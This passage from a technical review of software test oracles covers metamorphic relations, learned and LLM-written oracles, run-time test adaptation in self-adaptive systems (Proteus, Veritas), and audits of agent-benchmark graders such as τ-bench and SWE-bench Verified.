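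This is a metamorphic relation. Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues (2023), in *GenMorph*, define it as a necessary property of a function over two or more inputs and their outputs. They concentrate on pairs of runs, for which the relation has this form:

```
if   Ri(x1, x2)            then   Ro(f(x1), f(x2))
e.g. if   x2 = π − x1      then   f(x2) = f(x1)
```

One relation can check any number of inputs, but it is only a partial oracle. A faulty routine that returns 2·sin x would pass this test every time.

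Relations are useful for testing learned systems because a tester can often state them without labelling data. An image classifier that recognises a cat in a photograph should also recognise it in the mirror image. But whether this relation holds depends on the images. Mirroring a left-turn sign makes its arrow point right, so the correct label changes. A tester who developed the relation on animal photographs and then applied it to road signs would get false alarms from correct classifiers and would accept a classifier that ignores the arrow's direction.

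A similar relation for a driving model is that rain should not change the steering. The tester adds artificial rain to a recorded scene and requires the steering angles with and without rain to differ by at most 0.3°. This check is sensible if the model receives one image at a time and the speed stays fixed, since the road still bends in the same way.

The relation stops being sensible when the model controls speed as well as steering. In heavy rain a good driver slows down, and most cars need slightly less steering to follow a bend at a lower speed. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the front wheels of a typical car might need an angle of 2.6° at 80 km/h and 2.1° at 60 km/h. Both drives are correct, but the relation fails because the angles differ by 0.5°. A model that ignores the rain and takes the bend at 80 km/h steers the same way both times, so it passes, although the car may skid.

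The tester can repair this relation by changing either part. Adding "and the speed is the same" to the "if" part removes these false alarms, but the relation then cannot be used to check a car that correctly slows down. Replacing the "then" part with "the car stays on its side of the road and drives no faster than it did in the dry" works whether or not the car slows down. However, to write it, the tester has to know what good driving in the rain looks like, which a recording of the car in sunshine does not show.

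### Searching for relations automatically

Testers usually need expert knowledge to find metamorphic relations. GenMorph searches for them automatically in Java methods that work with numbers, Booleans and sequences. It chooses the "if" part of a relation from templates such as adding a constant to an input, swapping two inputs or reversing a list. For each "if" part, it evolves a "then" part that raises no false alarms on recorded runs of the original program and misses as few mutants as possible. Finally, it runs further tests and the OASIs tool to remove relations that fail on new inputs.

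The running example of Ayerdi and colleagues is pow(k, e), which raises k to the power e. One mutant leaves out a step that repeatedly squares k. For k = −128, the original and the mutant return these values:

| Version | pow(−128, 2) | pow(−128, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16384 | −128 |
| Mutant | −128 | −128 |

From these runs GenMorph could infer that pow(k, e) = k · pow(k, e − 1), which is a law of arithmetic, or only that pow(k, e) and pow(k, e − 1) always differ. On these runs, both relations hold for the original and fail for the mutant. But the second, weaker relation raises false alarms when k is 0 or 1, because the powers of 1 are all equal and so are the positive powers of 0. It also misses faults. The mutant returns 2 for 2⁸ and 8 for 2⁷, which are both wrong but satisfy the weaker relation because they differ.

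GenMorph found relations that caught more than 20% of the mutants, a modest standard, for 18 of the 23 methods tested. For 14 methods, the relations also caught faults that EvoSuite's generated tests and assertions had missed.

Extra tests can eliminate an accidental relation only if they include inputs on which it fails. Such inputs are easy to find for pow, because a random generator will soon produce 0 and 1. But a generator that varies the weather in a driving simulator and never includes roadworks cannot eliminate a relation about the marked lane that fails only at roadworks. Ayerdi and colleagues add that their tool models implemented behaviour, which may differ from the intended behaviour, so someone may still need to check the relations by hand.

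### Oracles that can answer "inconclusive"

A tool can also infer conditions about the test inputs alone. Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Test Oracles for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, do this to avoid running slow simulators. They start with a set of simulations and their verdicts, and learn rules that predict a verdict from the inputs. Two of their examples for self-driving cars are:

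```
road_angle > 64° and speed >= 100 km/h                         → fail
speed <= 20 km/h and slope < 2° and other_vehicles = 0         → pass
```

If a new test satisfies one of these conditions, the oracle gives the corresponding verdict without a simulation. If it satisfies none, the oracle returns "inconclusive" and the tester runs the simulator. A pruning step removes rules that could give opposite verdicts on the same test.

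The method that worked best evolves the conditions and scores them with the Ochiai formula, which programmers originally used to find suspicious lines of code. If a condition holds for F failing and P passing tests, and there are N failing tests in total, its score is:

```
score = F / √(N · (F + P))
```

A condition that covers 40 of 50 failures and 10 passing tests scores 40 / √(50 · 50), or 0.8. The score falls if the condition covers more passing tests or fewer failures.

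Each rule also has a confidence level, which is the share of the training tests it covers that had the verdict it predicts. The tester sets the minimum confidence for keeping a rule. Raising it from 70% to 80% would remove a rule with 70% confidence, so the oracle would make fewer mistakes but return "inconclusive" more often. For four simulators whose verdicts sometimes changed between runs, the researchers trained the oracle on different sets of verdicts, and its accuracy varied by only about 4% on average.

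An inconclusive verdict protects against an unfamiliar context only if the difference appears in the oracle's inputs. The rule for slow cars above uses only speed, slope and traffic, so it would still predict a pass for a slow car on an empty road with a fallen tree across it. Retraining the car can also make the predictions outdated, because the oracle's inputs don't include the car's behaviour. If a new model handles sharp bends safely at 100 km/h, the oracle will keep predicting failure until someone runs new simulations.

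The simulations' verdicts also come from an oracle. The learned rules give verdicts faster, but if that oracle was "stay within the marked lane", they will reproduce its errors at roadworks.

### Assertions for machine-learning notebooks

Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents that mix short pieces of code with their results, and most notebooks have no tests. Yao, Nimje and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks*, present a tool that writes assertions for them. It runs a notebook several times, records properties of the data and the model, and sets tolerances that allow for random variation, in the same spirit as FLEX. For a notebook that trains a network to read handwritten digits, the assertions include:

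```
the training table has 30,240 rows and 785 columns
its mean is 33.7, within 0.6
its variance is 6183.1, within 12.4
```

The tool generated 21,542 assertions for 585 notebooks from the competition site Kaggle. About 85% of the assertions checked the data, 11% the model's performance and 4% the model's structure. Together, they detected 72% of inserted faults such as wrong labels, extreme values and missing layers. SHAP, a popular library for explaining models' predictions, has adopted the underlying test framework.

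Yao and colleagues also applied assertions from the latest version of each notebook to 531 older versions, and the assertions failed on 370 (70%). They count these failures as regressions that the assertions could have caught, because they assume the latest version is the most reliable. But an assertion also fails if the notebook's author made a different, equally good choice in the older version, so some of the 370 are probably not real faults.

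These assertions suit a competition with a fixed dataset. If a company collects new digits from people who write with thicker pens, the mean brightness will change and the assertion about it will fail. The failure is a useful sign that the data has changed, but it doesn't show whether the model still reads the digits correctly.

### Oracles that language models write

A language model can write an oracle from what it reads and what it learned in training, so it isn't limited to recorded behaviour. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies of such oracles and asked what someone could cite to defend each oracle's verdict. They call this the oracle's source of authority.

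| Main source of authority | Studies |
|---|---|
| Documents, such as requirements and code comments | 35 |
| The current code or its existing tests | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 |
| Criteria that a person supplies | 7 |
| Other implementations | 5 |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 |

The running example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Suppose the programmer forgot that most century years are exceptions, so the function returns "true" for 1900. If a model derives an assertion from this code, it will check for "true" and the test will pass despite the bug, whereas an assertion based on the written rule will check for "false" and the test will fail. The two assertions can have the same form, so a developer can't tell from a test's code how far to trust it.

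In 65 of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the model writes an assertion or another artefact that ordinary software then checks. In 16, the model judges the output itself. Oracles that are too weak are reported in 38 studies, and oracles that are too strict in only 11. These counts show how often researchers mention a problem, which may not reflect how often it occurs. In 44 studies, researchers saw models assert behaviour that the program does not have. Yet researchers inserted faults to see whether the oracles would catch them in only 13 studies. In most, they compared the oracles with existing ones instead.

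Models that predict a verdict without writing an assertion can miss most failures in unfamiliar projects. Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026) measured this in *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*. Their model was 97.65% accurate on projects like those it trained on, but on unfamiliar projects it caught only 23% of the failures, and only 16% of its alarms were correct. An earlier model was 87% accurate on the same unfamiliar projects but caught only 3% of the failures. Only 9% of those tests should fail, so an oracle that always predicts "pass" would be 91% accurate. The failing cases in the unfamiliar projects also came from a different procedure, which may account for part of the drop in performance.

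### Tests outside the contract

A language model can write a test whose input the program is not supposed to accept, which makes the test wrong whatever output it expects. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, using programming competition problems, which each state the allowed inputs. Two models read the problems and wrote tests with inputs and expected outputs.

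For 114 problems, the researchers ran the inputs on three programs that the competition had accepted as correct. When all three programs gave the same answer, the two models' expected outputs matched it only 28% and 50% of the time. Both models were small (7 and 9 billion parameters), and current frontier models would probably do much better.

A common remedy is to replace the model's expected output with the output of one accepted program run on the same input. This removes the model's arithmetic errors, but the model may still choose an invalid input. Suppose a problem asks for the largest of n numbers, where n is at least 1, and a test sets n to 0. One accepted program happens to return 0 and a faulty program crashes. The test appears to have caught a fault even though the problem does not define a right answer for this input.

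Liang and colleagues measured how much using a single accepted program as the oracle exaggerates the gain when a tool tries to improve its tests. The tool made small changes to test inputs generated by the models and kept those that exposed the most faulty programs. With the single oracle, the share of faulty programs caught rose by about 12 percentage points for both models. The researchers then removed every test on which another accepted program failed or gave a different answer, and the gain shrank to about 2 points. Across all comparisons, using a single oracle inflated the measured gain by 9.46 to 14.85 points. Asking the model for more tests worked 6 to 19 points better than changing the old ones.

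To check whether the removed tests were invalid, two doctoral students read the problem statements for 300 disputed inputs without knowing how the programs had behaved. After weighting the sample to represent all disputed inputs, Liang and colleagues estimate that both reviewers would call 94.41% invalid and 3.60% valid. Disagreement between accepted programs is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a test is invalid.

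The competition problems come with a written list of allowed inputs, which adaptive systems often lack. When a car's test generator produces a road whose markings lead into a barrier, the scene may be a generator error or a realistic picture of roadworks. A filter that accepts only the kinds of road in the original specification would discard the tests that the new context requires.

### Where the intention can come from

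Daikon, GAssert, GenMorph and the notebook tool all infer conditions from what a system does, which can't establish what it should do. At the roadworks, a car that always drives into the closed lane would give them consistent data. The intended behaviour has to come from documents, other implementations or people.

One advantage of documents is that they don't change when someone retrains the system. In *Generating Automated and Online Test Oracles for Simulink Models*, Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019) translate engineers' requirements into oracles that run alongside a simulation. One requirement is that a satellite must point to within 2 degrees of its target after 2,000 seconds and stay there. The oracle measures how far the satellite exceeds this limit instead of only reporting a pass or fail, and it can stop a long simulation as soon as the limit is broken. The researchers could express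 all 98 requirements from 11 industrial cases this way.

But someone still has to interpret a document. Another of the satellite's requirements is that its maximum torque "must be equal to 0.015Nm", while the corresponding formula only forbids a higher torque. A satellite whose torque never exceeds 0.010 Nm satisfies the formula but not the literal sentence. The engineers very likely meant the formula, so a tool that translated the sentence word for word would raise false alarms. Documents also leave cases out, such as the scattered cones at the roadworks.

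Testers can quickly check thousands of cases against other implementations, and even one other implementation can make a large difference. When Liang and colleagues added a second accepted program to the first, the apparent gain from changing the inputs fell to about 4 points. Mughal and Bilal point out that the value of such a comparison depends on how independent the programs are. Several versions written by one language model are the weakest evidence, because they may all contain the same mistake. Two driving models can be just as closely related if their developers collected data on the same kinds of road.

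People can judge situations that no document covers, and their judgements can train an oracle. They often agree when the question is narrow. Arvan and colleagues' reviewers gave the same answer on 89 of 100 conditions, and the two doctoral students chose the same label for 275 of 300 inputs. But people who agree can still be wrong, and people judged assertions poorly in the OASIs study.

People are also too slow to judge every run, so in a new context it makes sense for them to concentrate on cases that the documents leave open or on which independent implementations give different results. They should also check a random sample of the cases where the implementations give the same result, because both can make the same mistake, such as driving into the closed lane.

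## Changing the tests of a system that adapts itself

A self-adaptive system may reconfigure itself every few minutes, so people can't revise its tests by hand after each change. Some researchers have built tools that revise the tests automatically while the system runs. These tools can remove false alarms, but they can also change a test so that it passes despite a fault.

### Two feedback loops

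Many self-adaptive systems follow a loop called MAPE-K, in which they monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using knowledge (the K) shared by all four steps. *Mitigating Uncertainty at Design Time and Run Time to Address Assurance* (Fredericks, 2015) uses a simulated robot vacuum cleaner as an example. The robot monitors its battery. If the analysis shows that the charge has fallen below, say, 50%, the robot plans a switch to a mode that sends less power to the wheels, executes the switch and goes back to monitoring.

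Some tests planned before release may no longer apply once such a system changes. For example, if the robot starts cleaning in a spiral, tests of its random path are irrelevant. Other tests still apply but check for the wrong value. Suppose a test requires a camera range of 1 metre, and a collision scratches the lens and cuts the range to 0.75 metres. The robot can operate safely with a range of at least 0.5 metres, so the test now raises a false alarm. In the earlier notation, C contains every state with a range of at least 0.5 metres and K contains only those with a range of 1 metre, a difference that caused no problems while the lens was intact.

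Engineers also can't test every configuration in advance. Fredericks's other example is a network of servers that keep copies of the same data in different places. Fifteen servers have 105 possible links between them, and the network can switch each link on or off, which gives about 4 × 10³¹ configurations.

Fredericks therefore proposes a second loop, MAPE-T, for the tests. It monitors the system and its surroundings, works out which tests are relevant, adjusts and schedules them, and runs them. In this loop, a tool called Proteus selects the tests, and another called Veritas changes their expected values.

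### How Proteus selects tests

Fredericks and Cheng, in *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe Proteus. Before release, an engineer writes a default set of tests for each configuration of the system. Every test in the set has one of three labels:

- Active tests run.
- Inactive tests have already passed since the last reconfiguration, so Proteus skips them.
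- Tests marked "not applicable" don't fit the configuration and never run in it.

When the system reconfigures itself, Proteus runs the default set of tests for the new configuration. Suppose this set has five tests. The first two check safety requirements, so they always stay active. The third is not applicable. The fourth passes, so Proteus deactivates it. The fifth fails, so it stays active and may need a new expected value. Proteus then runs the first, second and fifth tests again, and continues until all the tests have passed or the system reconfigures itself again.

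Proteus doesn't create new tests, and it relies on an engineer to plan for each configuration in advance. In a network with 10³¹ configurations, very many must share one default set of tests.

Skipping tests that have passed saves time, but a fault may appear after the relevant test has become inactive. Fredericks and Cheng expect the system's monitoring to detect the fault and trigger a reconfiguration, which would reactivate the test. A fault that the monitoring misses would remain undetected.

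### Deciding when a test needs changing

A failed test can mean that the system has a fault or that the expected value is out of date. OASIs leaves this decision to a person, but Proteus and Veritas make it with a utility function, a formula that scores how well the system is meeting one of its goals. For the goal of keeping the server network's running costs within budget, the formula is:

```
utility = 1 − cost / budget
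```

A utility of 0 means that the system has violated the goal. Anything above 0 counts as meeting the goal at least partly. Proteus compares the result of each test with the utility of the related goal:

| | Utility above 0 | Utility of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes | Correct: no action | Missed fault: reconfigure the system and change the test |
| Test fails | False alarm: change the test | Real fault: reconfigure the system |

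Fredericks and Cheng call the missed fault a false positive and the false alarm a false negative. They assume that all the utility functions are correct, so these functions are in effect the main oracle, and the tools adjust the tests to agree with them.

This is a strong assumption. One of Fredericks's example functions scores the robot's battery at 1 if the charge is at least 75%, 0.75 if it is at least 50%, 0.5 if it is at least 25%, and 0.25 otherwise. The score never reaches 0, so if a test depended on this function alone, the tools would treat every failure as a false alarm, even when the battery was almost empty.

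### How Veritas changes an expected value

Veritas works on tests that disagree with their utility functions, except for the safety tests. Like GAssert, it uses an evolutionary search, but it has to run alongside the system and therefore compares only two candidates at a time. One is the current test, and the other is a copy with a randomly changed expected value or range. After the next test run, Veritas keeps whichever has the higher fitness. For a test with a single expected value, the main part of the fitness is:

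```
closeness = 1 − |measured − expected| / |expected|
```

Veritas adds a bonus if the measured value lies within safety limits that an engineer set before release.

Suppose a test requires the robot to back away from a pet at a distance of 0.5 metres. Something then partly covers the sensor, and the robot reacts only at 0.35 metres, so the closeness is 0.7. A copy of the test that expects 0.4 metres has a closeness of about 0.88, and Veritas keeps the copy. Further changes move the expected value towards 0.35 metres, where the closeness is 1.

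The fitness is therefore highest when the test's expected values exactly match what the system did. The closeness formula does not distinguish correct from faulty behaviour, so only the utility functions and the safety limits prevent the search from accepting whatever the system does.

### What the experiments measured

Fredericks and Cheng tried Proteus, with Veritas enabled, in simulations of a network of 15 to 30 servers with failing links and lost messages. They used 36 tests, 7 of which the tools could not change. For comparison, a conventional plan ran each test whenever its conditions were met. Over 50 trials, Proteus ran significantly fewer tests than the conventional plan and had significantly fewer irrelevant tests, false alarms and missed faults. Fredericks found the same pattern for the robot vacuum cleaner, which had 72 tests, 17 of them fixed.

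This is weak evidence that the tests got better. The results are counts, so a plan that runs fewer tests will tend to produce fewer errors even if the tests are no better. The utility functions that guided the changes also determined what counted as an error. Fredericks and Cheng acknowledge that they measured the tests' relevance, not their ability to uncover faults. Mutation testing could measure that ability.

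Veritas contributed much less than Proteus. On the robot, Veritas alone reduced false alarms by a statistically significant amount but not missed faults, and adding it to Proteus did not significantly reduce the number of irrelevant tests. Veritas significantly raised the average fitness of the tests, but the averages with and without it were both close to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The details of the search also made little difference. *An Empirical Analysis of the Mutation Operator for Run-Time Adaptive Testing* (Fredericks, 2018) varied how far Veritas could change a test in one step. It compared seven settings: five fixed, one random, and one adjusted by an algorithm during the run. All seven produced fitter tests than no adaptation, with no significant difference between them. Fredericks attributes this to the safety limits leaving only a narrow range to search.

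If so, a simpler rule that accepts anything within the safety limits might work as well. The 2015 thesis made a related comparison by loosening the tests with fuzzy logic, which gives partial credit for near misses. Loosening the tests did not significantly reduce failures, whereas Proteus and Veritas together did. But the comparison did not test Veritas separately, and Proteus probably accounted for most of the difference.

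Running the tools also increased the server simulation's run time by 67%, from 13.8 to 23.0 seconds, but hardly changed its memory use.

### When a test adapts to a fault

In the example with the pet, the covered sensor is itself a fault. Someone could probably fix it with a cloth, but the adapted test passes, so nobody gets an alarm. A software bug that shortened the sensor's range could produce the same reading, and Veritas would respond the same way. Monitors that retrain themselves carry a similar risk.

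In another of Fredericks's examples, a test requires that the server network never split into disconnected parts. Veritas changes the expected number of partitions from 0 to 1, even though one of the network's goals is to have none. The tools allow this because the system may temporarily miss that goal, but an operator would still want to know about the split.

Keeping the safety tests fixed protects the most important requirements. If one of these tests conflicts with its utility function, Proteus alerts an engineer instead of changing the test. However, Proteus can still change the robot's other 55 tests, and a fixed test can go out of date, as the lane check did at the roadworks.

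Absolute limits on the expected values prevent a test from drifting indefinitely. If a tool could change a value by up to 10% at a time with no overall limit, seven changes could reduce the required distance from the pet from 0.5 metres to 0.24. Veritas has absolute limits, so it can accept a shorter distance only if an engineer has already judged it safe. But the engineer made this judgement before the new context arose, and reacting at 0.35 metres may be safe on carpet but too late on a slippery floor.

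The utility functions are a better safeguard when they get their information from a different source than the test does. If both rely on the covered sensor, both can be wrong. The robot simulation recorded the state of every object in the room, which a real robot's sensors could not do, so utility functions that use this data may work much better in a simulator than in a real home.

Requiring human approval addresses the danger most directly, because a person can find out why the robot is reacting late. Veritas records each change for later inspection but applies it without requiring approval first. Waiting for approval would leave an outdated test in place until someone had time to look at it. A reasonable compromise would be to run the old and new versions of the test side by side and show an engineer both results. The system could then continue working, and the original requirement would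 stay visible until the engineer decided.

People have a limited role in many existing approaches. *Self-Adaptive Testing in the Field* (Silva, Pelliccione and Bertolino) surveys 19 approaches published between 2012 and 2022. Nine involve people, but in several of these, people only start the tests or read the reports.

### How many approaches change the oracle

Field testing means testing software where people use it, either on the live system or on a separate copy in the same environment. Some researchers also include laboratory tests that use data from the field. Field tests can reveal failures that are hard to reproduce before release, but tests on a live system can slow it down or alter real data.

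Most of the approaches that Silva and colleagues surveyed change the inputs or the choice of tests. Twelve modify or add test cases, ten change the strategy, such as which tests run and when, and some do both. The survey lists only one as adapting the oracle. That approach builds its oracles at run time from a model of which features should be on in each context. For a phone app, a rule might be that video is off when the battery is low.

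The count depends on how test cases are distinguished from oracles. Silva and colleagues list Proteus and Veritas under test cases, although an expected value is part of an oracle. Including them would bring the total to three out of 19, and two of the three use Veritas.

An earlier review of 80 studies on field testing had already concluded that oracles must adapt to conditions unknown in advance. Progress may be slow partly because changing the inputs and the oracle together makes the results hard to interpret. One expert whom Silva and colleagues consulted warned that "the more objects changed at once, the riskier the adaptation itself".

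### A guarantee about performance

Testers can measure how well the system performs across many situations instead of writing an expected value for each one. *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2020) replaces individual pass/fail results with one statement about most future runs. For example, testers might state with 95% confidence that a web service will recover from server failures in less than 42 seconds on average in 97% of cases.

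To get such a result, the tester runs n random, independent tests and records the worst performance. The tester then chooses a share ε of future runs that may be even worse. If the true share were ε, the probability that none of the n tests would have shown such a result is:

```
β = (1 − ε)^n
```

With ε = 3% and 99 tests, β is 0.97⁹⁹, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at most 3% of runs will be worse than the worst one observed. Reducing ε to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 tests.

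The formula works for any distribution of results. FLEX could estimate a 99.9% bound from 100 runs because it assumed a particular shape for the tail. Without such an assumption, a 99.9% bound with 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs.

Mandrioli and Maggio applied the method to a simulated service for people with chronic illnesses. The software analyses a patient's condition and may then change a drug dose or send an ambulance. It can choose between several providers for each task, and it sends more requests to providers with higher weights. Each weight is between 1 and 1,000, and it rises by 50 after a success and falls by 50 after a failure. The tests randomly varied the number and type of requests and how available and reliable the providers were.

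This method doesn't need an oracle that determines the right provider for every request, but someone still has to choose what to measure and decide whether the guaranteed level is good enough. For example, if response time is the only measure, a fast response with the wrong drug dose counts as good performance.

The guarantee also requires the sampled scenarios to be independent, which is difficult when a system learns from its past. If the weights carry over from one test to the next, an early failure can affect many later results. Mandrioli and Maggio suggest waiting between tests on a running system. In a simulator, the tester can reset the weights.

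The scenarios must also occur in the tests as often as they will in use, and this assumption fails in a new context. Suppose that 1% of runs in the old context are worse than the bound, but 50% of runs in the new context are. If the new context makes up 10% of future use, the overall share is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, almost six times the 1% that the guarantee allows. Running more tests in the old context would only make the tester more confident in the 1% figure, which is too low for future use.

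The tester can repeat the procedure with scenarios from the new context, but needs to know what happens there and how often. This information is usually missing when a context is new. A monitor can at least warn that the old guarantee may no longer apply.

### Finding out what went wrong

A performance measure can show that a system is doing badly without showing why. *OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes this problem in a system that selects Chinese shares. AI agents wrote most of the changes to the system's code under human direction. From March to June 2026, the system's account lost 14.8% while the market index rose 5.7%. From July to September, it gained 15.2% while the index fell 12.5%.

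Around the time the model appeared to fail in the spring and then recover, the developers changed how the software loaded and combined predictions, and they retrained models. They had no complete record of which version had produced each recommendation, and people replaced some of the recommended shares by hand. All of this makes it hard to tell whether the model itself failed and recovered.

Market conditions are another possible explanation. Adjusting only for index movements, Liu and Chen estimated that the system underperformed by an annualized 58% between March and June. When they also adjusted for liquidity, momentum and volatility, the estimate fell to 25% and was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a fault in the software or the model, and the losses alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

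Liu and Chen propose recording the exact code, model and inputs behind every recommendation. A self-adaptive system needs a similar record that also includes the version of each test. Otherwise, when a failing test starts to pass, an engineer can't tell whether the system has improved or the test has become easier.

Even a complete record of which version ran doesn't show how another version would have performed. For the server network, engineers could replay the same link failures in a simulator with the old configuration and tests. Liu and Chen had only approximate simulations for comparison, because nobody can rerun the real market.

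## Graders for language-model agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a shop's order system. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that start from the same conditions each time. A benchmark's oracle is its grader, which decides whether the agent did the task. Others often reuse a benchmark for years with agents and software it was never tested with, so its grader regularly runs in new execution contexts.

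### How a benchmark decides success

τ-bench, from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents. Each task has four parts:

- a goal for the customer, such as returning one item from an order
- an environment, which consists of a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow
- a simulated user, which is a second language model that plays the customer
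- a grader with a reference solution, a list of tool calls that achieves the goal.

The grader compares the final database with the one the reference solution would produce. It also checks that the agent's replies contain specific text, such as an amount of money. The agent succeeds only if it passes both checks.

Comparing final states lets the agent choose its own steps. If it looks up the customer by email instead of by name, it still passes. But if the customer would accept a refund to either of two cards and the reference solution uses one, an agent that uses the other fails.

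Coding benchmarks usually grade agents by running tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the best-known one. The agent receives the code of a real Python project and a description of a problem that its developers have since fixed. After the agent changes the code, the grader runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, while others already passed and should still pass.

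### A grader that altered the database

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited τ-bench's grader as if it were any other piece of software. The database check works roughly like this:

```
agent_state = hash(database)
reset(database)
replay(reference_solution)
reference_state = hash(database)
return agent_state == reference_state
```

A hash is a short value computed from the data, so two databases with the same hash almost certainly have the same contents. The grader returns the correct verdict but never restores the database, which now contains the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

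This does no harm in τ-bench's own runner, the program that carries out the tests, because the runner uses the first verdict and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's program scored each episode (one attempt at a task) separately, after the session had ended. By then the database already held the reference solution, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

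Chen discovered this only after running 4,320 episodes on τ-bench's shop tasks. Rerunning them would have produced different conversations, because the models' provider does not let users fix the random seed or the model version. Instead, Chen replayed each agent's tool calls on a clean database and compared the result with the reference.

The replay seems accurate. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals character for character. The 137 episodes that had reached the step limit had never gone through the faulty procedure, and the replay reproduced the original verdict in all of them.

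With the corrected verdicts, the number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the right text in the replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Every changed result went from success to failure, so all the errors were missed faults. The size of the drop varied between agents:

| Agent | Original success | Corrected success | Original rank | Corrected rank |
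|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

The original lead of 0.3 points was too small to be meaningful, and so is the 1.2-point gap between the corrected top two. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is now 8.8 points behind the leader (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6). The faulty scores would therefore have led someone choosing between these agents to a different answer. A uniform correction couldn't have fixed the scores, because the losses ranged from 24 to 34 points across agents and exceeded 40 points on nine of the 30 tasks.

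Chen attributes the error to the combination of two programs, one with an unsafe side effect and one that read the database a second time. The error is not evidence that scores from τ-bench's own runner are too high. Both cases used the same grader code with different software around it.

### Testing the grader

People who use a benchmark tend to treat its grader as the definition of success, so they don't test it. Chen proposes eight checks. Five are invariants, which must hold whatever the task is:

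1. Calling the grader does not change the database.
2. Scoring an episode twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same database.
3. The order in which episodes are scored does not affect the verdicts.
4. If the grader crashes part-way, it restores the database and reports the error.
5. After a session ends, the database still contains what the agent left there.

The other three are known-answer controls. The grader must fail an agent that does nothing or only outputs the required text without doing the work. It must pass the reference solution, and it must accept an approved alternative spelling of a required text.

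Checking the five invariants doesn't require knowing the right verdict. For example, scoring an episode twice and comparing the results is a metamorphic relation. But a grader that passes every episode and never changes the database satisfies all five, and only the test with the agent that does nothing reveals the problem.

To see what the checks could detect, Chen inserted faults into the grader, as mutation testing does with ordinary programs. Chen made 21 faulty versions and tried each in τ-bench's shop tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial setting. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the faulty grader demonstrably behaved differently from the correct one. The checks caught 54 of these and raised no false alarms on the repaired grader. They also caught a copy of the original fault.

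The checks missed three of 57 cases, all involving the same faulty version, which suppresses its own errors. The crash check needs a visible error, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. Chen devised both the checks and the faults, so the detection rate for faults nobody has thought of could be much lower.

Chen then tried to apply the checks to AppWorld, a separately developed benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, but could not. The known-answer controls need the database that a correct solution would leave behind, which AppWorld creates only while its own program is running. Chen couldn't reconstruct it from the recorded calls. Three of the 21 tasks looked usable at first, but they were false positives caused by the faulty reconstruction. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. Benchmark developers could avoid this problem by letting outside programs load the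 correct final state.

### Changing the language of a test

A score can change with the test set-up even when the grader is sound. Chen varied the language of τ-bench's shop tasks, using corrected verdicts throughout. When the simulated customer wrote in Chinese instead of English, overall success did not detectably change. But one agent got stuck more often, in 13.2% of its episodes compared with 6.5% in English. When stuck, it sent at least five replies in a row of no more than two tokens (words or parts of words) without calling a tool.

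Next, Chen translated the documents that this agent reads:

| Documents in Chinese | Episodes in which the agent got stuck | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | – |
| Error messages | 4.5% | +5.2 |
| Policy | 2.6% | +5.1 |
| Tool descriptions | 0.6% | +9.6 |
| All three | 1.8% | +5.6 |

The error messages mattered least, although Chen had expected them to matter most. The exact order is uncertain because some rows come from different days, and the provider may have changed the model in between.

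These differences may come from the agent rather than from grader mistakes, because translating a document changes the agent's input and may really make it perform better or worse. In the earlier notation, the translation changes the reachable states R, and the grader may judge both the old and the new states correctly. The known-answer controls can help here, because if the reference solution passes in English but fails in Chinese, the grader is at fault. The database comparison doesn't depend on language, but the search for required text might, since translation can change a required word even when it leaves an amount of money unchanged.

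On the airline tasks, the effect of the customer's language was reversed. The agent got stuck in 9.7% of episodes in English and 4.3% in Chinese, so the results also don't show that Chinese generally helps or harms the agent.

### Correct fixes that fail the tests

A grader can work well for weak agents but become misleading as agents improve. To fix faults in the original SWE-bench, engineers reviewed 1,699 of its problems, with three people examining each one, and OpenAI published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By early 2026 the top score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

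At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task did not require. One task asked for a tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned. A working solution with any other name failed.
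- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for a strong model, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The research group Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

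The same flaws matter more as agents improve. An agent that solves half of the 500 problems fails 250, and at most a third of those failures can come from the 82 flawed problems. An agent that scores 80.9% fails about 96, and most of those failures could come from flawed problems. A perfect agent that couldn't guess what the flawed tests required would score about 84%. Near that score, the benchmark can't distinguish a very good agent from a perfect one.

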